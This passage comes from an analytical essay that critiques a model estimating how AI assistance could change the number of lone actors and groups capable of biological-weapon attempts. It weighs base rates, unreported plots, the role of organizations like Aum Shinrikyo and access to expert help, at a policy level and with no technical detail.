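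The rates might be too low, mainly because some attempts go unreported. If the specialists are right about ricin, public records could miss more than 95 percent of the people who intend to use a biological weapon. But a ricin poisoning is much easier to attempt than an epidemic, and many people who would poison an enemy would not want to kill strangers all over the world. The errors in the calculation are easier to establish than the number of hidden plots, so the lower rates deserve more weight.

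The same rates give a rough answer to how many people want such a weapon, whether or not they could make it. Applying the table's figures without AI to everyone in the three groups gives:

(0.15 × 0.3) + (20 × 0.03) + (200 × 0.01) ≈ 2.6 people a year

Of the 2.6 million people, all but about 50,000 lack a biology doctorate. At the appendix's rate of one in a billion, the total would be about one person every four or five years. The assumption about giving up implies that only about one in twelve would still be working after a year.

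### Groups, and people who know an expert

The model excludes the actors that have pursued these weapons most often. In the Maryland database, formal groups account for 64 percent of events, individuals for 14 percent and small independent cells for 8 percent. The rest are unknown. Righetti focuses on lone attackers because they are the least able to succeed today, so AI could help them more. But Montague, an analyst whom Righetti quotes, considers small ideological organizations the most relevant threat, because individuals lack the resources.

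The model also sorts people by education, not by whether they can get an expert's help. A graduate with no biology training might know a virologist. Four fifths of the biology PhDs in the table couldn't do the laboratory work without AI, so some of them would need an expert too.

This probably makes little difference to the result for lone attackers. If half of the people without a biology doctorate could have found an expert who would help them as much as the model, that half would gain nothing from AI. The other half would still add 0.027 capable attempts a year, or 82 percent of the total increase, compared with 0.006 from biologists. The history of recruitment suggests that far fewer than half could find such an expert. Even al-Qaeda, with members in several countries looking, ended up with a medical technician.

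Whether an organized group lacks experts is harder to judge, because it can have scientists and still lack the particular expert it needs. If such groups count as lacking experts, Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda, the insurgent network in Iraq and the Islamic State probably all qualify for at least one kind of weapon.

That adds only about one organization a decade to a count of individuals that may reach a few a year. But the organizations persisted much longer. Aum worked on biological weapons for years and could pay for laboratories and staff, while most lone attackers in Righetti's model would give up within three months. One more group like Aum could therefore add more danger than many lone novices, though there are too few such groups to estimate how much more.
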